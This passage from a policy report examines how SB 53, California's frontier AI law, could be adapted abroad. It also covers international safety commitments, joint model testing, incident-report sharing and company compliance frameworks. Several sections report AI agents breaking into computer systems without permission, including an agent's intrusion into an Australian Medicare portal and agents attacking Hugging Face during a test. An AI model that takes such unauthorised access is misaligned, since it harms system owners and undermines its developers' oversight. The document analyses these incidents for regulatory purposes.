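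The committee also wants "limited-use protections", which SB 53 lacks. Under these, regulators could not base a penalty on information that a company had been required to give certain authorities about a possible unauthorised act, but they could still investigate independently. This should encourage companies to report early. But a regulator might have no other evidence, particularly when only the company noticed the breach. Australia could limit the protection to reports filed on time.

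### The United Kingdom and Japan

The UK has no frontier AI law and therefore no compute threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models but depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's safeguards in its report *Guardrails for growth*. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute.

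SB 53 would help with some of these gaps by requiring incident reports and protecting whistleblowers, as the committee wants. But the committee also objected that companies apply different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether their models meet them, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. A British copy of SB 53 would allow both practices to continue.

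The committee wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable. The regulator could then demand independent verification, pause dangerous training and suspend services. The Society for Computers & Law presents the proposals as a response to the committee's hearings, where former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns. The proposals overlap with SB 53, but this account suggests that the committee did not borrow them from it.

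*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, covers harms including discrimination, privacy violations and sexual deepfakes. Few of these would meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so a government that copied the California law would still need other AI legislation.

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, four months before California's SB 53 became law. The act asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give guidance. It sets no compute threshold and imposes no fines. Japan could use the act to ask developers for copies of their SB 53 documents, but it would need a new law to penalise a refusal.

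### Adapting SB 53 for a country without a frontier developer

Rowan is an invented country with 20 million people, an economy worth $400 billion and no frontier developer. Larch, the invented company from the EU example, has $20 billion in worldwide revenue, including $60 million from Rowan, where it has no office.

| How well it transfers | Provisions of SB 53 |
|---|---|
| As written | Compute threshold, definition of catastrophic risk, ten framework topics, contents of transparency reports |
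| With a local substitute | Revenue test, agency that receives reports, official who enforces the law, whistleblower protection, public records exemption |
| Only with leverage over foreign companies | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, payment of penalties |

**Provisions that transfer as written.** Rowan should copy the definitions that determine what goes into published documents, since even small changes could force Larch to write new documents. The $1 billion damage threshold is high for Rowan, equal to 0.25 per cent of its economy but only roughly 0.025 per cent of California's. However, lowering it would require a separate risk assessment. Rowan would do better to keep the threshold for frameworks and write its own definition of a reportable incident.

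That definition could cover any case in which a model gets past the security of a computer system in Rowan without permission. Developers would have to report within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that this had happened, even if nobody was hurt. A duty limited to local systems should produce a manageable number of reports. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but it has confirmed access to data on only about five Australian government websites. Developers could include failed attempts, such as the agent's first one on an Australian health agency, in a quarterly summary.

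If Rowan kept the $500 million revenue threshold but counted only local sales, Larch would escape the main duties. Rowan should count worldwide revenue and apply the law to any developer that offers a frontier model to people in the country. The law should also cover developers whose agents enter systems there, because a model that a developer uses only internally can still break into a website in Rowan.

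**The enforcement body.** Australia plans to create a new regulator. Rowan would have only a few companies to supervise, so it might give the job to its existing cybersecurity agency. Finding staff for the work would be harder than naming the agency in the statute. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked who will test models and investigate incidents under Australia's plan. Rowan could start by handling filings and incident reports, which takes fewer specialists than testing models.

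**Whistleblowers.** Rowan can protect whistleblowers employed there, but Larch's safety researchers work in San Francisco. California's act protects them when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it does not list foreign regulators. Rowan could offer confidentiality to a researcher who contacted it, but could not stop Larch from firing them. The UK is in a better position because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British employment law applies.

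Larch might ignore a fine from Rowan because it has no property there to seize, and American courts often refuse to enforce foreign penalties. Rowan could require companies to appoint a local representative, as Korea does, and deny government contracts to those that break the law. Blocking Larch's models would be a stronger threat, but it would also harm businesses in Rowan that use them.

Larch could also leave Rowan, where it earns only 0.3 per cent of its revenue. That is probably enough to justify sending copies of existing documents, but it may not be enough to justify giving Rowan's evaluators access to unreleased models. Australia can ask for more because AI companies want to use data centres there. A government without that advantage could rely on evaluations by other countries' safety institutes, as the Australian committee suggests for companies that train abroad.

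### Filing existing documents or demanding new ones

Rowan could require Larch to send Rowan's regulator each framework and transparency report within five working days of publishing it in California. Larch would also have to confirm that the document applied to the models it offered in Rowan and list any differences, such as a safeguard it had not switched on there.

Anyone in Rowan can already read the published documents online, so the main benefit of filing them is that Rowan could penalise Larch for misleading the regulator if it falsely claimed that its local models had the same safeguards. The regulator could also keep a public register of past and current frameworks, which California does not have.

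A filing rule would give Rowan only information that Larch had already published elsewhere. Larch may have removed sensitive details, and its tests may not cover questions that matter in Rowan. For example, a model might refuse to explain a cyberattack in English but explain it in Rowan's language. Rowan could ask for a short annex covering tests in that language and any known access to computer systems in the country.

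Requiring a new framework would be harder to justify. Larch's method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons does not depend on where customers live. Rowan would have to pay experts to review a framework that largely repeated the Californian one, and Larch might delay new models there while writing it. A new framework makes sense if Rowan wants something the existing documents do not provide, such as proof that a model meets a safety level chosen by the government. Australia and the British committee are considering this kind of requirement, and SB 53 filings would not meet it on their own.

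### Relying on another legislature's definitions

If Rowan's law defines a frontier model by reference to California's current statute, California can change which companies Rowan regulates. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, Larch's model would fall below it, and the company's duties would end in Rowan as well as in California, without a vote in Rowan's parliament.

Copying the 10^26 figure into Rowan's own law would prevent this. But if California later changed its law, Larch might have to keep writing documents for Rowan alone. Rowan could instead adopt the version of California's definitions in force on a set date and let a minister accept later changes after public consultation. Parliament could still reject the minister's decision.

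A larger risk for Rowan is that Congress could displace SB 53 with a federal ceiling, in which case Larch might no longer have a Californian framework to file. Rowan's law should therefore accept equivalent documents published under New York, Illinois, EU or US federal rules. If Larch published none, it should have 90 days to write one covering the ten Californian topics.

With these safeguards, Rowan would risk little by borrowing definitions for published documents. It would save months of drafting, and a poor definition would mostly lead to missing or unhelpful documents until parliament corrected it. Borrowing California's definition of an incident would be much riskier, because Rowan might never learn that an agent had entered one of its hospitals' systems.

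## International commitments, reporting schemes and information sharing between regulators

Rowan, the invented country with no frontier developer, could save more by using other people's work than by copying their rules. Its regulator might accept a company's international promises, read its answers to a standard questionnaire, rely on another government's tests, or receive incident reports that another regulator has collected. Governments have made some progress on all of these since 2024, but the results mostly give a regulator background information and can't yet replace its own checks.

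### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government added more signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) that month, and CSIS counts 20 in all. Most of the promises reappear in later rules, though often in a different form.

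| Seoul promise | California, New York and Illinois | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Legal duty for large frontier developers | Full version goes to the AI Office; a published summary only if needed |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe thresholds in the framework | Set criteria for acceptable risk and justify them |
| Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | Binding only if the developer's own framework includes the promise | No release until the developer finds the risks acceptable |
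| Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks | Disclose the role of outside evaluators | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions |
| Give trusted bodies details too sensitive to publish | Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Send the AI Office the full framework and model reports |

The commitments do not mention whistleblowers, and legislators added the deadlines for reporting incidents. The resemblance does not prove that the states or the EU copied the Seoul text. CSIS attributes it to the same companies and experts working on several sets of rules at once. Rishi Bommasani, for example, co-wrote the report that Governor Newsom commissioned and was vice-chair of a working group on the EU code.

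The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. By late 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frontier safety policies, all of them signatories. The other eight signatories had either published no policy or published one that METR did not count. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline and finished its framework in August.

Fewer companies seem to have kept the harder promises. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, grades signatories. CSIS reports that Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter AI safety rules and grading involves judgement, so their grades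 are weaker evidence than a count of documents.

Nobody has the authority to settle a dispute over the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March without publishing safety information at the same time. Google said it was honouring its public commitments. Both positions were arguable because the Seoul commitments include transparency but set no deadline for each model. SB 53, which was not yet law, would have made the question simpler because it requires a transparency report before or at deployment.

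Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", according to Tech Monitor. The record supports him. Rowan could use a framework published under the commitments as a first draft of what it wants from a company, but a company's signature is poor evidence that it has done what it promised.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

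In October 2023 the G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, following talks that began at its Hiroshima summit. The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025 and published the first filings that April.

Companies answer questions in seven areas: identifying risks, managing them and securing information, transparency, governance and incident management, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. For example, they describe how they define and classify AI risks, test their systems and share information about incidents. These questions concern procedures, so a company can answer them without disclosing any incidents.

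About 20 organisations filed in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC and NTT. Meta and xAI did not file. Many of the organisations that filed do not train frontier models, so the number of filings is a poor measure of how much of the frontier industry the scheme covers.

Because companies answer the same questions, readers can easily find each company's answer on a given subject, but it is harder to tell whose practice is better. Suppose Larch, the invented frontier developer, writes that it "conducts extensive testing for biological risks", while a rival names three tests and the outside laboratory that ran them. The rival's answer is more informative, but Larch may have done more testing. The questionnaire sets no minimum standard for judging the two, and the OECD does not verify the answers.

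The filings also describe a company as a whole, while regulators usually need to know about a particular model. Rowan could use them to decide what to ask Larch, and could accept them in place of its own general questionnaire but not in place of a risk assessment. The scheme would be more useful if the OECD asked companies to link each answer to the framework or model report that supports it, so that regulators could check the claim.

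### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models. Eleven signatories, including the EU, backed closer cooperation on safety science in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024. A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the new name as part of a refocus on long-term priorities.

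Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Most of the institutes are not regulators. The main exception is the AI Office, which represents the EU and also supervises frontier developers under the AI Act.

In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on the same public benchmarks. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first obtained a score of 89.9 per cent and the US 96.4 per cent. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) attributes the gap to differences in how each team's software extracted the model's answers and how much text it let the model write. After the teams compared code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent.

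If a law had set a limit of 90 per cent on that test, a software setting would have put the same model above the limit in one country and below it in the other. The institutes found the problem only because they shared their code and the model's full output. A regulator that had received only Singapore's first score would have had no reason to doubt it.

The results on a reading test differed because the teams had deliberately chosen different instructions. The model scored 73.3 when the UK team gave it basic instructions and no worked examples, and 82.7 when the US team asked it to reason step by step and refined the instructions for the test. Both scores are valid, but a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities should prefer the method that produces the model's best performance, since a determined attacker would also refine the instructions.

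In February 2025, Singapore, Japan and the UK led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The participating institutes tested two open models in ten languages. They found that safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and that automated graders were more reliable in some languages than in others. These findings support asking Larch for tests in Rowan's own language.

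**Agents, July 2025.** The same three countries led tests of AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The exercise again focused on how to run such tests. The US did not take part, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which coded each institute's role in all three exercises, found no later exercise published by the network.

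The network completed its first best-practice guide at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guide's topics, including choosing benchmarks, keeping settings comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping logs. These are sensible answers to the pilot's problems. If two institutes followed the guide and recorded their settings, a regulator could at least see why their scores differed.

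None of the three exercises judged, or was meant to judge, whether a new frontier model was safe to release. A closer precedent for relying on someone else's tests is the work of the American and British institutes, which jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024 and published joint reports. The institutes did not approve the models, however, and they depended on access that the companies had granted voluntarily, which Rowan would find hard to obtain.

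Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about tests while withholding dangerous biological or cyber data and methods for defeating safeguards. Withholding this material is prudent, but a foreign regulator would need some of it to check a result properly. The regulator would have to see it in confidence or trust the institute that ran the test. For now, regulators can adopt the network's methods but should not treat its published scores as clearance for a model.

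### Who may receive California's incident reports

Regulators exchange much less information from incident reports, which record what models have done, than from tests of what models might do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries. It found that fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. The report cautions that its sample should not serve as a ranking, and public information could miss confidential arrangements between governments.

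California's law shows how such a gap arises. Section 22757.13(e), which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services pass on incident reports and whistleblower reports to:

- the Legislature;
- the Governor;
- the federal government;
- "appropriate state agencies".

No foreign regulator is on the list. New York's DIGIT may not be covered either, since "state agencies" in a California statute most naturally means California's own. Legislators who name four recipients usually mean to exclude others. The office could argue that the list only gives examples, because the section does not expressly forbid other transfers, but a cautious official would not rely on that argument to send a confidential report abroad.

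The rule is stricter for the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to California. These summaries are not on the list of documents that officials may pass on, and the office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

Suppose someone in Rowan uses Larch's stolen model to make a toxic gas that injures several people there. Larch must report the incident to California, but California has no clear power to tell Rowan. It could send the report to the federal government, which might warn Rowan but isn't required to under this law. The state's annual summary would come too late and would not identify Larch.

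The 24-hour rule for imminent danger offers a more direct route, because a developer can alert an authority outside the United States. If a second attack in Rowan seemed likely, the best reading of Larch's duty would be that it should call Rowan's police.

Rowan's regulator can send information to California more easily than it can get information back. California must provide a reporting channel for developers and members of the public, and the regulator could probably use it as a member of the public. But the office only has to review reports from developers and may ignore the others.

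### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's DIGIT is better placed to build an exchange between regulators, because the RAISE Act lets it consider new requirements on sharing information. It could, for example, ask developers to list every other regulator they have told about an incident. DIGIT would then know which regulators to contact, though the list would not give it power over foreign officials.

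Illinois's emergency agency can design the reporting form but cannot add duties. It could match the form to New York's or the EU's, but requiring developers to also notify foreign governments would need a new statute.

The EU has the clearest legal route for sharing information with foreign regulators. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with them under a confidentiality arrangement that offers adequate protection. Rowan's national regulator could seek such an arrangement. California's position is less certain, because the Act refers to the authorities of "third countries" and California is only part of one. Even if the EU accepted California as a partner, California would still lack a clear power to send anything back.

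None of these regulators can assume that another will forward a report. When OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the Australian government learned of it from the company.

### Secrets and public records

Trade secrets should rarely prevent an exchange of basic reports. On California's form, a developer gives only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It can usually do this without revealing how it trains its models. Later updates may contain more, such as the design of a monitoring system. Before passing a report on, California's officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but the law does not give the developer a veto.

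National security is a stronger reason for withholding details. A report might explain how a model helped someone make a weapon, or describe an unrepaired flaw in a power company's network. American export controls could also restrict some technical information. A regulator can often remove these details and still send a useful warning. For example, it can tell Rowan that a stolen model has helped to make a toxic gas without including the recipe.

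California exempts incident reports from its public records law, but the exemption does not bind Rowan, where a journalist could request the same report under local law. The EU's law on access to documents has exceptions for commercial interests and public security, though officials apply them case by case. California would therefore want a promise of confidentiality before sharing reports.

A California agency that shares exempt documents with a foreign regulator would want to keep its right to withhold them from others. Under the state's public records law, an agency can lose that right by disclosing an exempt document to an outsider. The law makes an exception for disclosure to a governmental agency that agrees to keep the document confidential, but it does not specifically mention foreign agencies. The legislature could add a sentence clarifying whether they are covered.

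### What a workable sharing agreement would need

As with the EU, California's easiest option would be a non-binding memorandum. Each side would still need power under its own law to send reports. California could get this by adding foreign regulators with suitable confidentiality rules to the list in section 22757.13(e). The memorandum could then cover five points:

1. **Which events to share.** The trigger should be an effect on people or computer systems in the other jurisdiction, or a serious flaw in a model that companies offer there. If California shared only its own critical safety incidents, it would leave out most break-ins that injure nobody.
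2. **A short warning, then a fuller report.** The warning would name the model and describe the event, the known harm and any urgent precautions. It should go out within a day of the regulator receiving the developer's report. Technical details could follow on request.
3. **Confidentiality.** The recipient would limit access to named staff, refuse public requests as far as its law allowed, and ask before passing the report to anyone else.
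4. **Use in enforcement.** The two sides should decide in advance whether a shared report can support a penalty. A simple rule would let the recipient use the report to open an investigation but require it to obtain its own evidence.
5. **A common reference number.** Larch might report one theft to four regulators. Without a shared number, they could count it as four incidents.

In the toxic gas case, California could send Rowan a one-page warning on the day it received Larch's report. Rowan would then use its own law to ask Larch for the full account. Rowan would rely on California for notice of the event but would still assess its significance independently.

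Any such agreement is limited because a regulator can share only what it receives. A wider Californian definition of an incident would therefore help Rowan more than exchanging reports faster under the present definition. Requiring developers to copy each report to every affected regulator would also avoid many of the legal problems, because developers can share their own information. Regulators would then need to exchange only their conclusions and any reports that developers had failed to copy.

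### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents without first agreeing on any rules for developers. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington that month, the White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The two countries are due to hold another exchange by November, according to the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

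Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with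 Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but did not explain what they would require or when the two sides would negotiate them.

The public accounts don't specify which incidents count as serious, how quickly a government must report one, or whether either side has used the channel. An American official might see an AI agent's hack of a Chinese ministry as a minor testing error, while the ministry sees it as an attack. Without agreed criteria for reporting, the US might not warn China in the kind of case where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

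The channel could still help in such a case, even though the United States and China regulate developers differently. If the United States quickly told China that an agent had escaped from a test, China might decide not to retaliate. California could contribute indirectly, because its law lets it send incident reports to the federal government. But the state does not take part in the dialogue and has no assurance that a Chinese warning would reach it.

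Trump's position makes it harder to predict whether the promised guardrails will become common rules. VOA reports that in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing on a definition of a serious incident would be a modest result, but it would be more useful to the channel than another general promise to cooperate.

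## Company compliance documents and technical standards

A company can bring two governments' rules closer by writing one document that satisfies both. OpenAI tried this on 28 May 2026 with its Frontier Governance Framework. The document serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code of practice.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* as expressly designed for California, New York and Illinois. However, the only AI safety laws the framework names are California's and the EU's. Most of its text should still work in New York and Illinois, which copied California's ten framework topics.

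New York's law may require more detail on technical standards than California's. OpenAI says in one sentence that its approach draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and a US government risk framework. This probably satisfies California's law but looks too brief for New York's stricter wording.

### Where the strictest rule sets the practice

OpenAI applies the document to any model that California or the EU covers, and combines their lists of risks. Harmful manipulation comes from the EU code, while murder, assault, extortion and theft by an autonomous model come from California's act.

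California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but OpenAI's merged definition mentions only "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in damage. A model that might seriously injure 60 people without killing anyone falls outside that wording. OpenAI also states that its definition includes all catastrophic risks under California's law, so a court would probably interpret it to cover serious injuries.

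| Subject | Stricter rule | What OpenAI promises |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | EU, which adds manipulation | Covers manipulation, but has not yet set risk tiers for it |
| Release | EU, which requires acceptable risk | No deployment while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
| Changes to the framework | California, which sets a 30-day deadline | Publishes material changes and reasons within 30 days |
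| Updates to model reports | EU | Updates only for models subject to the EU's AI Act |
| Failure to follow the framework | EU | A plan to fix the failure, only for the EU code |
| Incident reports | New York and Illinois, with 72 hours | Reports within "the required deadlines", without naming any |

The strictest rule therefore shapes what OpenAI promises about releasing models, but not everything else. Because the release promise is in OpenAI's California framework, California's Attorney General could try to enforce a commitment that began as an EU requirement. A breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI uses what it calls a "holistic judgment" to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

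### Separate documents for law and company policy

OpenAI still has its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic likewise covers SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" in a new Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document (*Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025).

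This division affects what a state can enforce, because OpenAI and Anthropic have each identified which document is their frontier AI framework under SB 53. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53 in February, the dispute concerned the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could now answer a similar complaint by arguing that the promise was outside its designated framework. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would still apply, because it is not limited to the framework.

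Likewise, under Anthropic's division between the two documents, SB 53's duty to publish and justify material changes within 30 days would apply to the company's compliance framework but not to its scaling policy. Anthropic revised the scaling policy in February 2026.

Anthropic's legal compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary scaling policy. According to the company's transparency page, updated in July 2026, the scaling policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement did not mention manipulation. The EU code is the most likely reason for its addition, since California does not require it and the European Commission's enforcement powers were about to begin.

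Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) presents its risk process as the company's own protocol rather than as compliance with a particular law. But it also covers harmful manipulation, and its process ends in a "risk acceptance determination". That term comes from the EU code, and OpenAI uses nearly the same heading.

Companies whose frameworks have similar headings can still make different decisions. When Google judges whether a risk is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with few safeguards are already available, because releasing its own would then add little risk. OpenAI's governance framework does not describe such a comparison, so the two companies could follow their frameworks correctly and reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

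Other developers are also adopting the EU's vocabulary. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) states that it complies with California's law, while xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses terms from the EU code. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document that companies can adapt, uses the EU's concept of systemic risk and includes reports on internal use, which California requires.

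Company compliance documents have become fuller but not necessarily stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority for decisions.

### OpenAI's argument for "reverse federalism"

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026), OpenAI proposes basing a federal law on state laws, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". States would develop similar laws, Congress would turn their common requirements into a federal law, and that law would then override state rules on the same risks. OpenAI also wants common audit standards so that one audit can serve several jurisdictions.

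In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asks state legislators to have their states "mirror one another" on three elements: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. He warns that other additions could cause "policy creep" and produce a patchwork of rules that diverts developers' resources from safety. He also says states should not handle highly technical reviews or major national security decisions.

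Lehane's argument is strongest on duplicated work, such as registering the same company in several states. But mirroring other states' laws provides no way to distinguish a useful addition from policy creep. Lehane now counts audits among the essentials, yet Illinois had to depart from the California and New York laws to require them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's bill, but they disagree about when and how far federal law should override state frontier laws. OpenAI favours overriding them once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. Anthropic (2026) would allow this only if federal law at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposals, and only for the functions that Congress took over. It wants courts to resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

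Anthropic's proposals go beyond the state laws on several points. They would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, if the developer also met a revenue or spending test. They would require a report when someone steals a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt. Independent evaluators would assess both the risks and the developer's account of them.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June proposal would clearly have required a report when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month later. OpenAI's proposal covered incidents "involving deployed models", but the agents were in a test. Anthropic's proposal covered a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during training and testing, which was a real change from its earlier position.

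### Why companies might support these rules

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. Supporting such a law costs developers little, especially if nobody checks compliance systematically. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) identifies this lack of systematic checks as a weakness of SB 53. Low cost explains support for Illinois's bill less well, because that bill requires an annual audit.

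**Influence over legislation.** OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025 but now wants to use it as the basis for a federal law that would displace it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that OpenAI released its blueprint for the federal law the day after a White House executive order on AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met congressional leaders that same week. Companies may also have influenced the state laws from the start. CSIS finds that modest bills close to industry practice passed while stricter ones failed.

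The rules could burden some developers more than their rivals. A $2 million audit, for example, would cost a developer that earns $500 million a year 0.4 per cent of its revenue, but one that earns $20 billion only 0.01 per cent. The rules might also be harder to meet for a large company with a less developed safety programme. Meta opposed New York's bill through affiliated groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025). This shows that developers disagree about the rules, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic supported them to harm Meta.

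Anthropic may sincerely support safety rules. In December 2025 it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition intensified. A careful company would have good reason to want this, since it could otherwise lose business to a less careful rival. The same argument would also suit a company that only wanted to raise its rivals' costs.

PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported a separate bill limiting developers' liability for disasters. In its June blueprint, OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. Anthropic's proposals rule out any immunity based on complying with federal rules.

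Public statements cannot settle which explanation is right, but companies' choices can provide better evidence.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Supporting any rule that many states share, whether strict or weak | Supporting a costly rule in only one state |
| Influence over federal law | Losing interest in state laws once Congress has acted | Asking Congress to let states pass stricter laws |
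| A burden on rivals | Seeking thresholds or tests that a rival would struggle to meet | Supporting rules that cost the company more than its rivals |
| Real support for safety | Accepting checks before the law requires them, and publishing bad results | Lobbying privately to weaken rules it supports in public |

One test of a company's priorities is its response to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's proposed federal floor. A company that mainly wants a single rule should oppose it, while one that puts safety first could accept it. Another test is whether OpenAI or Anthropic commissions and publishes an Illinois-style audit before 2028.

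OpenAI's wish to shape federal law seems to best explain both its change of position on SB 53 and its insistence on eventual preemption. Cost and preemption explain Anthropic's position less well, because it asks for stricter rules and would leave the states more power. But a proposal places little burden on a company until a legislature adopts it, so Anthropic's response to an actual bill would be stronger evidence.

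### How a technical standard gains legal force

Common rules can also come from standards bodies, which are mostly private organisations that publish agreed methods. Following a standard is usually voluntary. In the EU, it can gain legal force in four steps:

1. The European Commission asks the official European standards bodies for a standard that supports a law.
2. Their technical committee writes a draft, and national standards bodies comment and vote on it.
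3. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
4. The legal presumption of compliance then protects companies that follow the standard.

The presumption means that if Larch, the invented frontier developer, followed such a standard for testing biological risks, the Commission would need evidence that Larch had still broken the AI Act. If the standards bodies don't produce a standard, the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which create the same presumption.

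State frontier laws give standards less force because the laws only require developers to describe how they use standards. The developer's wording therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI's statement that ISO 42001 "informs" its approach is almost impossible to breach. Its framework also mentions certification to ISO 27001, an information security standard. If OpenAI lost that certificate and left the claim in place, an attorney general could easily prove the claim false.

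Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows a recognised risk framework. The law names one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance, so its legal force comes entirely from the Texas law.

Auditors create a third route because Illinois names no specific standard for auditing frontier developers. If the first large audit firms adopted the same checklist, later auditors would have good reason to use it, and courts might treat it as normal practice. The people who wrote the checklist would then influence what the law required, even though no legislature had voted on their work.

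### The state of the standards

| Body | Relevant work | Dates and delays |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, with its partner body IEC | ISO 42001, on managing AI within an organisation; ISO 42006, on the bodies that certify it | Published December 2023 and July 2025 |
| CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies | Standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems | Due April 2025; in October 2025 the bodies aimed for late 2026 |
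| NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Risk framework; guidance on misuse and on benchmark tests | Framework published January 2023; misuse guidance reached a second draft in January 2025, and benchmark guidance a first draft in January 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Technical reports on safety frameworks and testing; information sharing | Founded July 2023; announced wider information sharing in 2026 |

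None of this work gives an Illinois auditor a complete test for a frontier developer. ISO 42001 comes closest to an auditable standard, and Anthropic has a certificate for it. The certificate shows that a company has policies, assigns responsibility and reviews its work, but not that its latest model is safe or that testers had the two weeks promised in its framework.

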